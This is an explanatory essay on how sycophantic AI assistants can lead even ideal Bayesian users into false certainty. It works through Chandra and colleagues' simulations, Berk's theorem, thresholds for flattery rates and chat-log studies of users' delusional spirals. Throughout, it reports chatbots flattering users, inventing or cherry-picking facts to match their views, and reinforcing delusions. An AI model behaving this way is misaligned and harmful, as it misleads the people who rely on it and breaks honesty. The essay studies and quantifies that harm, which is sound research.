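# When a wrong model of an AI assistant leads a rational user to false beliefs

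## How a user learns from an assistant, and where a wrong model of it leads

People who ask an AI assistant questions treat its answers as evidence and adjust their beliefs. How much an answer should change a user's beliefs depends on what it says and on how the assistant chose it over other possible answers. A user can be wrong about how the assistant chooses even if her reasoning is otherwise sound. Statisticians and economists have studied this problem for sixty years, mostly without AI in mind, and have found that such a person can keep collecting evidence indefinitely and become certain of something false.

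*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), by Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, gives the example of a woman who tells a chatbot that she is having doubts about the flu shot. The day's news has two relevant items: a study has found no link between vaccines and autism, and a child has had a severe allergic reaction to this year's shot. The chatbot mentions the allergic reaction. How much she can learn from this depends on how the chatbot decides what to say, which she can't tell from its words. If it picked one of the two items at random, its answer is small but fair evidence against the vaccine. If it picked the item that suited her doubt, it would have mentioned an allergic reaction on any day that had one, so its answer is weaker evidence. If it would have invented a reaction on a day without one, she has learned nothing.

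The same difficulty arises in older probability puzzles, several of which Grünwald and Halpern analyse in *Updating Probabilities*. In one, two of three prisoners, a, b and c, will die, and the jailer knows which. Prisoner a asks him to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names c. Prisoner a's chance of survival now depends on how the jailer chooses whom to name. If the jailer names c whenever he truthfully can, a's chance rises from one third to one half, which is also the answer a gets by taking the message at face value and ruling out only c's survival. If the jailer picks at random when both b and c are to die, a's chance is still one third. If the jailer avoids naming c whenever he can, b is the survivor and a has no chance. Taking a message at face value is safe only when the message was equally likely in every state of the world that it leaves open, and Grünwald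 and Halpern show that this condition holds rather infrequently.

The right decision can also depend on what data the software learned from. In *2-Step Agent*, Nyberg, Tugnoli and colleagues (2026) imagine a clinician whose software predicts that a cancer patient has two months to live. If the software learned from patients who had minimal treatment, heavy treatment may extend the patient's life. If it learned from patients who had the heaviest treatment available, palliative care is kinder. In their simulations, a single wrong prior belief was enough to leave a perfectly rational clinician's patients worse off than if she had no software, even when the prediction model was sound.

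### Bayes' rule and the user's model of the assistant

Bayes' rule fixes how evidence should change a probability, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{true}\mid\text{answer})}{P(\text{false}\mid\text{answer})}=\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})}\times\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{false})}$$

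The user multiplies her prior odds on a claim by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of the assistant's answer if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Statisticians often call it the Bayes factor, as *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so over a long conversation the user can keep a running total of her log-odds, adding or subtracting an amount for each independent piece of evidence.

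Both probabilities in the ratio depend on the assistant's *selection rule*, which is how it actually chooses its answer given the facts available to it and what the user has said. The user cannot observe this rule, so she uses her *user model*, which is what she believes the rule to be. Chandra and colleagues use separate symbols for the two, and Bayes' rule does not require the user model to match the selection rule.

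A user model is *misspecified* when the true selection rule is not among the possibilities it allows. A user can be badly informed without having a misspecified model. Someone who thinks the assistant is almost certainly impartial, but gives a one-in-a-hundred chance to the way it really works, can still correct the mistake, provided that different states of the world produce different data (a condition called identification). If she gave the real rule no chance at all, no amount of data could convince her of it. Economists apply the idea more generally. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) applies it to a consumer who mistakes a nonlinear price schedule for a linear one, and to a teacher who has never heard of regression to the mean and so misjudges the effects of his praise and criticism.

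The selection rule in much of what follows is *sycophancy*, an assistant's tendency to favour answers that agree with the user's stated view, even when that view is illogical or inaccurate (*It's Not Always Sycophancy*, 2026). Agreeing with a user who is right does not count, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) grades agreement by whether the user's claim needed correcting. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 then state-of-the-art models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

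An assistant's sycophancy, though, is separate from misspecification, which is an error in the user's beliefs about the assistant. A sycophantic assistant does the most damage to a user who thinks it is neutral, and there is some evidence that people do think this. According to Stanford University (2026), participants in research by Cheng's team rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI as objective at the same rate. Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, added that users know in general that models flatter, so the main problem may be that they don't notice the flattery when it happens. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), on LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for health and relationship advice, cites nine participants who described AI as unbiased, neutral, logical or objective, and two who gave model bias as a reason to avoid it. These impressions come from particular groups and don't establish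 how common the belief in an impartial assistant is, but they do make it a realistic belief to attribute to a user.

The assumption that the user is rational is less realistic. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) reports an experiment in which 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21, then saw an AI recommendation and could revise their judgments. Participants with extreme beliefs barely changed them when the recommendation agreed, but changed them a good deal when it disagreed. A standard generalisation of Bayes' rule, which implies small changes near the extremes whichever way the evidence points, fitted the averages worse than two non-Bayesian alternatives.

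Chandra and colleagues defend assuming a perfect reasoner on the grounds that she sets an upper bound on how robust people can be. That is plausible but not guaranteed, since a person who stops reacting to agreeable answers once she is fairly confident might avoid false beliefs that a strict Bayesian would form. The better reason to start with the ideal user is that she makes no mistakes in calculation, so any false belief she ends up with must come from her model of the assistant or from bad luck.

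### A running example

Suppose a user initially thinks a claim is equally likely to be true or false. Many facts bear on the claim, and each independently supports it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. The user knows these probabilities, which Chandra and colleagues used in their simulations, but she has to guess how the assistant decides which fact to report.

Suppose the user believes the assistant reports facts at random. A supporting report then multiplies her odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an opposing report divides them by 1.5. One of each cancels out, so only the difference between the two counts matters. If she sees 12 more supporting reports than opposing ones, she goes from even odds to about 130 to 1, just over 99% confidence.

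Suppose the claim is true. The user's long-run belief depends only on the share of reports that support the claim. The odds below are for a user who has received exactly that share.

| Share of reports supporting the true claim | Lead after 100 reports | Her odds on the truth | Long-run belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 supporting | 3,325 to 1 | certain of the truth |
| 0.55 | 10 supporting | 58 to 1 | certain of the truth |
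| 0.50 | none | 1 to 1 | never settles |
| 0.45 | 10 opposing | 1 to 58 | certain of the falsehood |
| 0.40 | 20 opposing | 1 to 3,325 | certain of the falsehood |

In the middle row, where the value is exactly half and the reports are independent of each other, the lead behaves like the score in a fair coin-tossing game, which eventually passes every level in both directions. The user therefore swings forever between being 99% sure of the truth and 99% sure of the falsehood.

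If the assistant really does report facts at random, the share of supporting reports is 0.6 and she comes to believe the truth. Moderate interference is enough to reverse this. If an assistant reports a random fact three times in four and otherwise gives an opposing report regardless of the facts, the share of supporting reports drops to 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45, and she moves towards certainty in the falsehood. A strong initial opinion only delays this. On average, about 170 reports are enough to cancel initial odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth.

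A user who knew how this assistant worked would learn the truth from the same reports. She would expect 45% of reports to support the claim if it were true and 30% if it were false. A supporting report would still multiply her odds by 1.5. An opposing report would multiply them by 0.55/0.70, or about 0.79, rather than the trusting user's 0.67, because she would expect many opposing reports even if the claim were true. After 45 supporting and 55 opposing reports on a true claim, her odds would be about 146 to 1 in favor of it, while the trusting user's would be about 58 to 1 against it.

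### Berk's theorem

The general result behind the table comes from the statistician Robert Berk's *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (1966). Statisticians already knew that belief converges on the true value when the model is correct. Berk showed that when the model is wrong, belief still narrows, but to whichever of the allowed possibilities fit the data best.

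"Best" has an exact meaning here. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of a hypothesis is the average, over the data that actually arrive, of the logarithm of the ratio between the real probability of each observation and the probability that the hypothesis gave it. It is zero for a hypothesis whose predictions are exactly right, and large for one that keeps giving low probability to things that keep happening. For a coin that lands heads at a real rate *q*, the divergence of the hypothesis that the rate is *θ* is

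$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\theta)=q\log\frac{q}{\theta}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-\theta}$$

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates the theorem with a fair coin and an observer who considers only four rates of heads possible: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Their divergences from the true rate of 0.5, in natural logarithms, are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511. The observer settles on 0.6, which is false but has the smallest divergence. This is her *best-fit belief*, the one among those she considers possible whose predictions are closest to the data she receives.

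She also settles on 0.6 quickly. Esponda and Pouzo give a version of the theorem in which the probability of anything short of the best fit shrinks exponentially with the number of observations, at a rate that depends on the gap in divergence. The gap between 0.6 and the next-best fit, 0.3, is 0.067 per toss. If she initially considers the two equally likely, her odds in favour of 0.6 are about 800 to 1 after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and about 10²⁹ to 1 after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads.

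This is why more data can make an observer more confident in a false belief. Her confidence in 0.6 measures only how much better it fits the tosses than 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9 do, not whether it fits them well. A rate of 0.5 would fit better than all four, but it was not one of her candidates. A single toss can narrow 0.6's lead over one of its rivals, but on average each further toss widens it. To notice the problem, she would have to check whether a coin with a rate of 0.6 would really give 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, and Bayes' rule, applied to her four candidates, does not require that check.

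The user in the running example is in the same position, but with only two candidates. Because she thinks reports are random, she expects 60% of them to support the claim if it is true and 40% if it is false. If 45% of reports actually support the claim, she finds that "false" fits better, because 45% is closer to 40%. If exactly 50% do, the two candidates fit equally well, and Berk had already warned that beliefs need not converge when there is a tie. In Esponda and Pouzo's example of a tie, an observer watches a fair coin but considers only two possible chances of heads, 25% and 75%, and the observer's belief swings between them forever.

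A similar problem in survey research is called the Big Data Paradox. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake among Indian adults in 2021 with figures from the country's official vaccination portal. One survey had a median sample of 25,000 and was off by 37% on average, while the other had a median sample of 2,700 and was off by 14%. The larger sample was not random, and its size gave a narrower margin of error around a worse estimate. Survey margins are not Bayesian beliefs, but in both cases someone mistakes selected data for a random sample and so assumes that more of it makes the estimate more precise.

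Berk's theorem in this form assumes that the learner's actions don't affect the data. In a conversation they may, because what the user says or asks can change what she hears next. Esponda and Pouzo extended the theory to such cases with Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which the learner's actions are optimal given her beliefs, and her beliefs fit the data those actions produce as well as her model allows.

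### Slow learning, temporary false confidence and false certainty

A user who holds a false belief after a long conversation may be in one of several situations, only some of which are alarming.

A user who has been in doubt for a long time may have good reason to be, because she may simply be learning slowly. Suppose half of the assistant's reports are random facts and the other half are coin tosses presented as facts. A true claim then gets 55% supporting reports and a false one 45%. A user who knows this multiplies or divides her odds by only 1.22 with each report, so she needs 23 more reports on one side than on the other to become 99% sure. If the claim is true, this takes 230 reports on average, compared with 60 for a user whose assistant is impartial.

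*Temporary false confidence* comes from luck. Even an impartial assistant will sometimes draw a run of opposing facts about a true claim. If the user's model is correct, this will only rarely make her very confident in the falsehood. As the statistician Richard Royall put it, in a line quoted in *ALL-IN meta-analysis* (2021), "strong evidence cannot be misleading very often." Each report about a true claim multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by two thirds with probability 0.6. The average multiplier is exactly 1, so her expected odds do not grow. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the same property for its own posterior odds and combines it with an inequality that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. By this inequality, a user who starts from even odds has at most a 1 in 99 chance of *ever* reaching 99 to 1 in favour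 of the falsehood, however long the conversation. In the running example the exact chance is (2/3)¹², or 0.8%.

The ceiling no longer holds when the user's model of the assistant is wrong, even if she will eventually reach the truth. Consider a *naive user* of the coin-tossing assistant, who updates by Bayes' rule but assumes that the assistant is impartial. She changes her odds by a factor of 1.5 after each report and becomes 99% sure of the truth after 120 reports on average, much sooner than the better-informed user. But she has a 9% chance of being 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, compared with 1% for the better-informed user. If she cancels a vaccination appointment during that time, learning the truth later may not help her.

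In *false certainty*, the permanent condition, the user's probability for a false hypothesis approaches one. The naive user ends up there when only 45% of reports support a true claim. More conversation makes her beliefs less accurate, because the average report pushes her further from the truth. She still has a 9% chance of becoming 99% sure of the truth at some moment through a lucky run of reports, but later reports push her back toward the false hypothesis.

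Neither a single measurement of a user's confidence nor a count of users who ever cross a threshold can separate these cases. Chandra and colleagues count a simulated conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches 99% confidence in the falsehood at any point in 100 rounds. This is a sensible measure of danger, since brief false confidence may be enough to cause a harmful decision, but it groups users who would have recovered with users who never would. Even their perfectly impartial chatbot produced a few such conversations, and by Berk's theorem, all of those users would have recovered if the conversation had continued.

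## A user who does not know that the assistant flatters her

In the examples so far, the assistant interfered in the same way whatever the user thought. A sycophantic assistant's answers, however, depend on the user's opinions, which in turn depend on its earlier answers. If she happens to lean towards a falsehood, the assistant gives her more evidence for it and she leans further.

In 2025, the press reported cases in which something like this seems to have happened. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant, was using ChatGPT for routine office work when he began asking it about simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion under someone's control. The tone of its answers then changed, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* (2025). Chandra and colleagues write that within weeks he believed his universe was false, and that he took more ketamine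 and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The AI Incident Database's *Eugene Torres* page says only that he "reportedly" followed such advice.

Allan Brooks, who owned a small business in Canada, became convinced that he had made a hugely powerful discovery in mathematics and that the world's future depended on him. Fortune (2025) reports that he and ChatGPT exchanged more than a million words over 300 hours, in an episode that lasted around three weeks. Neither man had a history of mental illness. Chandra and colleagues wanted to know whether a conversation could lead someone who makes no errors of reasoning to a false belief like this.

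### One round of the conversation

Each round of the model has four steps. In the first, the user voices an opinion, which she picks at random according to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that the claim is true, she speaks for it with probability 0.7 and against it with probability 0.3.

The assistant then sees two facts, each of which supports a true claim with probability 0.6, as in the running example. In the third step, it answers impartially with probability 1 − π, picking one of the two facts at random and reporting it truthfully. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever answer will most raise her confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not that answer is true. This rule doesn't steer her towards a particular conclusion, and the assistant doesn't know whether the claim is true.

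Suppose that vaccines are safe and the user has just voiced a doubt about them. The assistant has to invent something to please her only when both facts favour vaccines, which happens 36% of the time. The rest of the time, at least one real fact supports her doubt.

In the last step, the user updates her belief. A naive user treats every report as a randomly chosen fact, so each one shifts her odds by the usual factor of 1.5, even when the assistant made it up.

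If the claim is true and *p* is her current probability for it, the chance that the next report supports it is

$$P(\text{supporting report})=0.6(1-\pi)+\pi p$$

The first term comes from impartial answers and the second from flattering ones. With an impartial assistant, the chance that a report supports the true claim is 0.6 in every round. With π = 0.5, the chance starts at 0.55 because she starts from even odds. One supporting report raises it to 0.60, and one opposing report lowers it to 0.50. If the first two reports both oppose the claim, her confidence in it falls to 31%, and the chance that the next report supports it falls to 0.45. From then on, each report is more likely to oppose the claim than support it, unless a run of supporting reports restores her confidence.

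### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Every user started from even odds, and they counted the users who at any point became 99% sure of the falsehood. Hardly anyone did with an impartial assistant (π = 0). The rate was already significantly higher at π = 0.1, and it kept rising to one half at π = 1. They chose the settings arbitrarily, but report that other plausible values gave the same pattern.

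In a random sample of ten conversations at π = 0.8, some users quickly became sure of the truth and others of the falsehood, though all ten had the same assistant, the same starting belief and the same world to learn about.

At π = 1 every answer is flattery, so the reports contain no information about the claim and the two outcomes are equally likely. Chandra and colleagues say the outcome follows the opinion the user voices first, which is mostly right. Their rules imply that 74% of users end up certain of the view they voiced first, while the rest voice the opposite view soon enough afterwards to end up certain of that instead.

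Some of the damage might come from false information alone, so the researchers also simulated an assistant that invents facts without regard to the user. With probability π it gives a random answer, as likely to support the claim as to oppose it, and otherwise it answers impartially. This assistant also misled some users, but significantly fewer than the flattering one at every π above zero. At π = 1 its answers amount to coin tosses, and one can calculate that about 23% of users would become 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 tosses, compared with the 50% whom flattery misleads. A flattering invention that pushes a user the wrong way makes the next flattering answer more likely to push her the same way, whereas random inventions don't affect one another.

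### Where her belief ends up

The simulations stop after 100 rounds. The outcome of a longer conversation follows from the formula above, although Chandra and colleagues do not derive it.

Take a user who is already almost sure of the falsehood. She voices it nearly every time, so nearly all the flattering answers support it too. The truth gets support only when the assistant answers impartially and the fact it picks happens to favour the truth, which has probability 0.6(1 − π). A naive user's belief moves in whichever direction most of the reports point, so she stays where she is if

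$$0.6(1-\pi)<\tfrac12,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \pi>\tfrac16$$

False certainty is therefore stable when π, the share of answers that are flattery, is above 1/6. If π is below 1/6, reports supporting the truth outnumber those opposing it on average, whatever she believes, and she eventually learns the truth however badly the conversation begins.

Certainty of the truth is stable at every sycophancy rate π. A user who is nearly certain of the truth hears supporting reports with probability 0.6 + 0.4π, so she becomes confident faster with a flattering assistant than with an impartial one. When π is above 1/6, she can settle into certainty of either the truth or the falsehood, depending largely on luck in the early rounds. Both outcomes resemble the Berk–Nash equilibria of Esponda and Pouzo, because her belief determines what she says, and her belief best fits the evidence she receives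 in response.

How many users end up on the wrong side can also be calculated. Let *uₙ* be the chance of a supporting report when supporting reports lead by *n*, and give each lead a weight *wₙ*, with *w₀* = 1 and *wₙ* = *wₙ₋₁*(1 − *uₙ*)/*uₙ*, a rule that works in both directions from zero. For a user who starts from even odds,

$$P(\text{false certainty})=\frac{\sum_{n\ge 0}w_n}{\sum_{\text{all }n}w_n}$$

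When π is 1/6 or less, the bottom sum is infinite and the chance is zero. Starting the bottom sum at *n* = −12 gives the chance that she is ever 99% sure of the falsehood. The table gives both chances, along with the chance that she is ever that sure when the inventions are random.

| Sycophancy rate π | Supporting reports when nearly sure of the falsehood | Ever 99% sure of the falsehood | Permanently certain of the falsehood | Ever 99% sure of the falsehood, random inventions |
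|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.8% | 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 3.3% | 0 | 1.3% |
| 0.2 | 48% | 9.3% | 5.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.3 | 42% | 17.4% | 16.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 47.1% | 47.1% | 61.9% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

The row for π = 0.1 shows how the simulated rate can rise even when flattery does no permanent harm, because the rate includes users who would later recover. This level of flattery makes a user about four times as likely to become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point in an unlimited conversation. The increase is somewhat smaller within 100 rounds, since some users reach 99% later. All of these users recover, but slowly. A user who is 99% sure of the falsehood needs about 135 more rounds on average to return to even odds, compared with 60 if the assistant is impartial. Someone who saw only the first 100 rounds could easily conclude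 that she would never recover.

At π = 0.2, just above the threshold, 56% of the users who become 99% sure of the falsehood never recover. The figure rises to 96% at π = 0.3 and almost 100% at π = 0.5. The simulated rates count every user who reaches that level of certainty, including those who later recover, so they are a good guide to lasting harm when flattery is frequent but a poor one when it is rare.

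If the assistant invents reports at random instead of flattering the user, each report supports the truth with probability 0.6 − 0.1π, which is above one half unless π is exactly 1. For any π below 1, the user eventually learns the truth and any false confidence is temporary, though she learns more slowly as π rises. At π = 0.9, random invention will at some point make more users 99% sure of the falsehood than flattery will. Within the first 100 rounds, however, flattery misleads more users to that degree, because random invention takes much longer to make a user that confident.

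The threshold of 1/6 does not depend on the user's starting belief. Nor does it depend on the slightly odd assumption that she sometimes voices the view she thinks less likely, because a user who is nearly certain voices the same view almost every time. It does depend on how informative the facts are. If each fact supports a true claim with probability *q*, and she knows this, the threshold is 1 − 1/(2*q*). With weak evidence (*q* = 0.55), flattery in one answer out of eleven is enough, while with strong evidence (*q* = 0.9) it takes flattery in 44% of answers. The threshold never rises above one half, and Chandra and colleagues cite a rough estimate of 50% to 70% for the sycophancy rate of frontier models.

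Above the threshold, the user's starting belief affects how likely she is to end up certain of the falsehood. At π = 0.5, the chance is 0.4% if she begins 88% sure of the truth and 93% if she begins 88% sure of the falsehood. An impartial assistant would bring her to the truth in both cases. This kind of flattery is therefore most dangerous to people who arrive with a mistaken suspicion, who would also gain most from an impartial answer.

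### Recorded conversations

The most detailed evidence about real cases comes from two studies of chat logs, each covering 19 people who showed signs of delusion while using chatbots. The studies share several authors and seem to use nearly the same logs.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) analyses 391,562 messages from 4,761 conversations. Some participants answered a survey that asked for volunteers, and others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. The researchers drew up 28 codes for things that users and chatbots say, used a Gemini model to apply them to every message, and compared 560 of its judgments with their own.

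They found markers of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages, but this figure is not an estimate of π. One of the most common markers, present in 36.3% of chatbot messages, is a summary of what the user has said, which need not flatter anyone. Another, in 37.5%, is a claim that the user or her ideas have grand significance. The automatic labels for this marker were unreliable, since most human raters in the validation sample agreed with only 4 of the 13 that Gemini had assigned. These chatbots almost certainly flattered their users often, but we can't estimate how often to within a factor of two from the logs.

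Some of the individual histories resemble the model. One participant came to believe there was a way to see into the future after the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly. The chatbot then praised the participant's plan to notify space agencies. Another participant cited articles and acquaintances' opinions as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, and the chatbot dismissed that evidence.

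A simulated conversation of 100 rounds has 200 messages, and 18 of the 19 participants exchanged more than that. The largest log has 121,415 messages. The median conversation had only 14, but a user can carry her beliefs from one conversation to the next, so the model's long-run behaviour is more relevant to people like these than its first 100 rounds.

The logs provide no test of the model's central claim, that flattery causes the false beliefs. Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion. The model implies that an equally sycophantic assistant would leave many other users confident and correct, and those users would have no reason to join a support group. Without data on them, there is no way to tell how often flattery does harm, or whether the 19 users would have been better off with a different assistant.

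The second study, *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026), addresses that question somewhat more directly. It tests the sceptical explanation that chatbots only echo delusions that would have developed anyway. Television and radio have long supplied the content of people's delusions without necessarily causing them. The researchers labelled each of 390,447 messages yes or no for whether it endorsed a delusion. By this measure, 15.3% of the users' messages did, and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

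They then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades from turn to turn. In the model, the user and the chatbot each influence their own later messages and the other's. To test the sceptical explanation, they removed the chatbot's influence on the user and fitted the model again. The fit became much worse. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which compares the two fits, was 2,988. The full model has three more parameters, so the statistic would typically be around 3 if the chatbot had no influence on the user.

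With so many messages, even a very small effect could produce a large statistic, so the estimated effect sizes are more informative. For an average participant, the fitted values imply that one delusional message from the chatbot multiplies the odds that the user's next message is delusional by about 1.7. It also directly multiplies the odds for the user's second message by 1.25 and for the third by 1.1. The user's delusional messages have a stronger but shorter effect on the chatbot. If nothing delusional has come up yet, the chatbot's next message has about a 7% chance of endorsing a delusion, and a delusional message from the user raises that to about 21%.

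Both halves of the loop appear in the data, at least as patterns in time, but they may not be causal. If a user's state of mind worsens over an evening, she may write more delusional messages and also draw more of them from the chatbot. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured causes could make their results wrong, and that the experiment that would settle the question is unethical. The labels are another weak point, because the language model that assigned them was also shown the three preceding messages. If a delusional message from the chatbot made the user's reply look more delusional than it was, the estimate of the chatbot's influence would be too high.

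In the model of Chandra and colleagues, each report permanently shifts the user's log-odds, but in the logs a chatbot message loses half its direct effect within a single turn. The difference may arise because the labels record what people wrote, not what they believed, and someone can hold a belief for hours without repeating it.

The other mismatch is more serious. Chandra and colleagues' assistant has no memory and responds only to the opinion the user has just voiced, so it would follow her at once if she changed her mind. The real chatbots apparently did so less readily. Once a chatbot had endorsed a delusion, it tended to keep doing so. This influence of the chatbot on itself was the strongest overall, raising the log-odds of a delusional message by 1.09 on average, compared with 0.24 for the user's influence on the chatbot.

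Suppose that half the time the assistant repeats the side it took in its last answer, and otherwise follows the original rule. This persistence would leave the threshold at 1/6, because a nearly certain user would still receive the same long-run share of supporting reports. But the reports would come in longer streaks. A naive user who counts each repetition as a new fact would become temporarily confident in a false belief more often, and above the threshold, an early streak of misleading reports could leave her confident in it.

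Both studies also describe particular chatbots. Where Moore and colleagues could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o and 11.8% with GPT-5. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit by Kirgis and colleagues, a research assistant noted that GPT-4o reinforced delusions with "a complete absence of protective factors". In a note on GPT-5, a research assistant wrote that the model consistently challenged the user's inaccurate claims, though often after an opening phrase that seemed to validate them.

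### What the rational user leaves out

Chandra and colleagues point out that people in these cases often show symptoms that a model of belief does not cover, such as spending excessive time with the chatbot and withdrawing from their friends. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány and colleagues, 2026) includes such symptoms in the mechanism. In its account, cognitive biases combine with the chatbot's tendencies to reinforce the belief, while the user's emotional bond with the chatbot deepens and she becomes more isolated. The chat logs offer some support. Every participant expressed at least friendly affection for the chatbot, and conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after a message of romantic interest from either side as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to write such messages.

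The model also treats the claim under discussion and the user's view of the assistant as separate matters. This is reasonable for a claim about vaccines. But in about half of the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, the participant discussed whether the AI was sentient, and one participant came to regard the chatbot as omniscient and sacred. Someone who believes that will give the chatbot's next answer far more weight than a factor of 1.5. Her false belief then makes her user model worse, and the model does not include this effect.

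Isolation matters even for a perfectly rational user, because the assistant is her only source of evidence in the model. Suppose that half the assistant's answers are flattery and that she also hears equally informative facts from an impartial source. False certainty remains stable unless more than two thirds of the reports she receives come from that source. Brooks's 300 hours over about three weeks average about 14 hours a day, which would have left little time for anyone else.

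Michigan Public (2026) reports that he became less certain when the people he had contacted did not respond, and that he lost his certainty after he took ChatGPT's claims to Google's Gemini, which eventually told him that they were impossible. A naive Bayesian would have been harder to persuade with outside evidence. At π = 0.5, a user who is nearly sure of the falsehood receives about 40 more reports for it than against it in every 100 rounds. This multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 11 million, and a second opinion would have to be strong enough to cancel that entire increase.

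People can escape false beliefs more easily by deciding that the source was unreliable and discarding everything it told them. The naive user can't do this, because she assigns zero probability to the assistant flattering her. Real people don't always do it either. According to Chandra and colleagues, both Brooks and Torres came to suspect that their chatbots were sycophantic but kept spiralling, which is a problem for any explanation based on ignorance alone.

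A rival model drops Bayes' rule altogether. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, treat belief as a quantity *H*, the log-odds of the delusional view against the objective one, which drifts continuously under two forces. The user's own scepticism pulls it back towards her usual state, and feedback from the assistant pushes it further in whatever direction it already leans. When she has no prior bias either way,

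$$\frac{dH}{dt}=aH-2r\sinh H$$

Here *r* is the rate at which she would switch between the two views on her own. The gain *a* is how strongly the assistant echoes her multiplied by how much she enjoys flattery. When *a* is below 2*r*, her belief returns to even odds. Above 2*r*, even odds become unstable, and she settles into one of two opposite convictions.

The model of Ghosh and colleagues, like that of Chandra and colleagues, has a threshold beyond which flattery can sustain a false belief. Below the threshold, Chandra's naive Bayesian learns the truth from the impartial answers, while Ghosh's user stays undecided unless the model includes a separate term for outside evidence. Above it, the Bayesian becomes more certain with every round, while Ghosh's user settles at a fixed level of confidence, about 90% when *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 2. Strong outside evidence can still change her mind after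 months of conversation, which is closer to what happened to Brooks. But Ghosh and colleagues chose their rates and gains for illustration and did not estimate them from conversations, so it isn't yet clear whether real users are near the threshold.

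## A user who takes the facts she is shown for a fair sample

An obvious remedy for flattery is to stop the assistant from making things up. Developers already try to do this with methods such as retrieval-augmented generation, in which the assistant looks up documents and cites them in its answer. To test the remedy, Chandra and colleagues repeated their simulation with an assistant that could report only true facts. With probability π it still tried to please the user, but only by choosing which of its two facts to mention. If both facts went against the opinion she had just voiced, it still had to report one of them.

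Fewer naive users became 99% sure of the falsehood than when the assistant could invent facts. But the rate still rose with π and was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1.

Everything this assistant reports is true, but the user wrongly assumes that it chose the facts at random. In the flu-shot example, she would think it had been just as likely to mention the reassuring study as the allergic reaction.

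### How much truthfulness protects her

Suppose the claim is true. If the user says it is true, a flattering answer supports it unless both facts oppose it, so the answer supports it 84% of the time. If she says it is false, a flattering answer supports it only when both facts do, which is 36% of the time. A user who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false will say each half the time, so flattering answers support it 60% of the time on average, as an impartial assistant's would. At the start of the conversation, then, this kind of flattery doesn't push her either way on average.

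That changes once she leans. A user who is nearly sure of the falsehood voices it almost every time, so

$$P(\text{supporting report})=0.6(1-\pi)+0.36\,\pi$$

This falls below one half when π is greater than 0.1/0.24, or 5/12. Chandra and colleagues don't derive this threshold, but it follows from their rules. For an assistant that can invent facts, the threshold is 1/6. If between 17% and 42% of answers are flattery, banning invention therefore makes a potentially permanent error temporary.

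The increase in the simulations at π = 0.1 must consist of users who would have recovered. In an unlimited conversation at that rate, 1.3% of users become 99% sure of the falsehood at some point, compared with 0.8% for an impartial assistant and 3.3% for one that invents facts. At π = 0.5 the figure is 6.4%, and about half of those users never recover. Even when every answer is flattery, 85% of users end up certain of the truth, because the assistant sometimes has no fact that supports a doubter's view and has to show her one that contradicts it.

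These figures depend heavily on the number of facts the assistant can choose from. Chandra and colleagues used two for convenience, which is the smallest number that allows any choice at all. With *k* facts, a flattering answer to a convinced doubter supports the truth only if all *k* facts do, which has probability 0.6ᵏ. False certainty is then stable if

$$\pi>\frac{0.1}{0.6-0.6^{k}}$$

The last column of the table uses the same method as the earlier calculations and assumes that the user starts from even odds.

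| Facts to choose from | Flattery needed for stable false certainty | Permanently certain of the falsehood at π = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | impossible | 0 |
| 2 | 41.7% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 26.0% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 19.1% | 24.1% |
| 10 | 16.8% | 30.4% |
| free to invent | 16.7% | 31.0% |

With ten facts to choose from, the assistant fails to find one that suits a doubter in only 0.6% of rounds, so it almost never needs to invent anything. A rule against false statements protects the user well when few facts bear on a question, but that protection almost disappears as the number grows. Better search tools could therefore make things worse for her, because they would give a flattering assistant more facts to pick from, even though each answer would be better sourced.

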